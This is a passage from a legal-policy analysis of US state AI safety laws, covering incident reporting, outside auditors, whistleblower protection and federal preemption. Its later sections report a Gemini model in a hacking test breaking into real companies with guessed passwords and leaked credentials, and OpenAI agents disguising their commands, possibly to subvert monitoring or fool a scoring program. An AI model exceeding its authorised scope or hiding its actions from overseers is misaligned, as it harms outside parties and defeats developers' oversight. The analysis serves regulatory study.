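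New York requires the same disclosure about outside evaluators as California. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final RAISE Act left out the whistleblower protection and third-party audits that earlier drafts included. But the Institute for Law & AI describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader than California's, because it covers contractors and dangers that don't involve breaking the law. A freelance red-teamer may therefore be safer reporting a danger in New York than in California.

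The new office can consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements to report information after a critical safety incident. It might use this power to learn about near misses, though a developer could argue that only the legislature can widen the definition of an incident.

### Outside auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each developer chooses its own auditor to check whether it has complied with the act. Most of the act applies from January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

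LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on access, reporting, record-keeping and publication of the audit results. The public should therefore learn something from each audit, although trade secrets and security concerns will probably limit how much.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from trusting developers' own reports to independent verification. What an auditor can verify depends on the developer's promises. An auditor can check whether a developer kept a commitment in its framework to search the logs of every outside test, but a developer whose framework mentions only "appropriate monitoring" might pass without ever opening the logs.

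The developer must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). It is less clear whether an auditor who discovers an unreported incident must tell the state. Financial auditors have such a duty when a company ignores a serious illegal act. Without one, an AI auditor might wait to record the incident in its annual report, long after a warning would have helped.

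Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as protection for employees, so the auditor's staff may not qualify.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that seems not to have become law, would have set up voluntary outside review of AI developers. In its original form, the bill had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify developers, and it gave certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Each body would propose its own rules for what developers had to show it, and would send the Attorney General and the Legislature an annual report, mostly of combined results. The bill did not give these bodies a clear duty to warn the state of an urgent danger. They would also have had a reason to be lenient, since developers could choose among them.

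AB 1405 would have regulated auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Auditors who carry out audits required by state law would have enrolled on a public register, and anyone could have reported an auditor's misconduct to the state. The audited company would have received the audit report. The bill mainly left it to the law requiring each audit to determine who appoints the auditor and what the auditor can access, and it would not have required auditors to report dangerous models to the state. A similar register could still help Illinois, where the value of an audit depends on whom the developer hires.

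The enacted laws impose these duties:

| Law | Who must ask | Who must tell | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Nobody, unless the developer's framework promises it | Frontier developer | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for urgent risks | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 2026 |
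| RAISE Act, New York | Nobody, unless the developer's framework promises it | Frontier developer | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority for urgent risks | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers | January 2027 |
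| SB 315, Illinois: incidents | Nobody, unless the developer's framework promises it | Developer | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for later violations | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois: audits | Large developer, by hiring an auditor | Auditor and developer, under the act's reporting rules | The annual audit | Yearly | The developer, and the public through the published results | Civil penalties, as above | January 2028 |

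### Gemini's break-ins under both definitions

This hypothetical assumes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both applied when Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July 2026, and that the Gemini model involved was large enough to be covered. The second assumption is uncertain because the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January.

The category for stolen weights does not fit, because nobody is known to have accessed Gemini's weights. Loss of control fits better, because Gemini was supposed to attack an imaginary company and broke into real ones. But this category applies only if the loss of control causes "death or bodily injury", and nobody was hurt.

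The deception category requires no injury, but the model must use deception "against the frontier developer". Gemini guessed a password and used login details it found online, all against outside companies. Google could not have relied on the category's exemption for testing, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and Irregular was testing the ability to hack. This exemption is much narrower than the EU AI Act's exemption for research and testing.

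The best argument for reporting is based on catastrophic risk, because the definition includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. But the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The more natural reading is that a risk of mass casualties materializes when the casualties occur, though a lawyer could argue that it begins to "materialize" as soon as a model attacks a real company, so that smaller harm is enough. Even this broader reading requires some harm, and Google says there was none. The cost of changing passwords and checking for damage might count as harm, but it would be a weak basis for a report.

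Google would therefore have had no duty to report under either law. If the break-ins had qualified and Irregular's warning had come on 30 July, a report would have been due by 2 August in New York and by 14 August in California.

New York's original text would have made this a much closer case. It covered the critical failure of technical controls and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The open internet connection was arguably a failed control, and nobody had asked Gemini to attack three real companies. Google could have answered that Gemini stopped after identifying the systems as real, so its behaviour showed no increased risk. The legislature removed this definition in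 the amendment that the Governor signed in March 2026.

There is a stronger case that the attack on Hugging Face was a critical safety incident. SB 53 was already in force and covered OpenAI. Some of the agents disguised the commands they ran, which could count as deceiving their developer to subvert its monitoring. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring program, not OpenAI, or that the small deceptions investigators found did not materially increase catastrophic risk. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent one.

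### The federal position

No federal statute seems to require AI developers in general to report safety findings or hire outside evaluators. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce it in court, and an auditor's access and freedom to warn others will still depend on its contract with the developer.

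The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more power to obtain information because it can compel companies to produce documents. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC could demand an evaluator's unredacted report, or compare a developer's public safety claims with its test results. It is unclear whether it has done either. Developers must answer such demands, but the FTC's general powers do not require them to volunteer findings.

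The Trump administration wants federal legislation to replace the separate state laws, and Pozza, Scott and White say the RAISE Act is in tension with that aim. A proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, and Congress does not seem to have overridden them.

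A congressional override of the three states' laws would affect other states too. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that these laws have created a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same advanced models across the country. If Congress cancelled the state duties without replacing them, companies could follow the White House accord and still not report a serious incident to any regulator.

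California and New York can already let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option in New York would still have to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sent the original to federal authorities.
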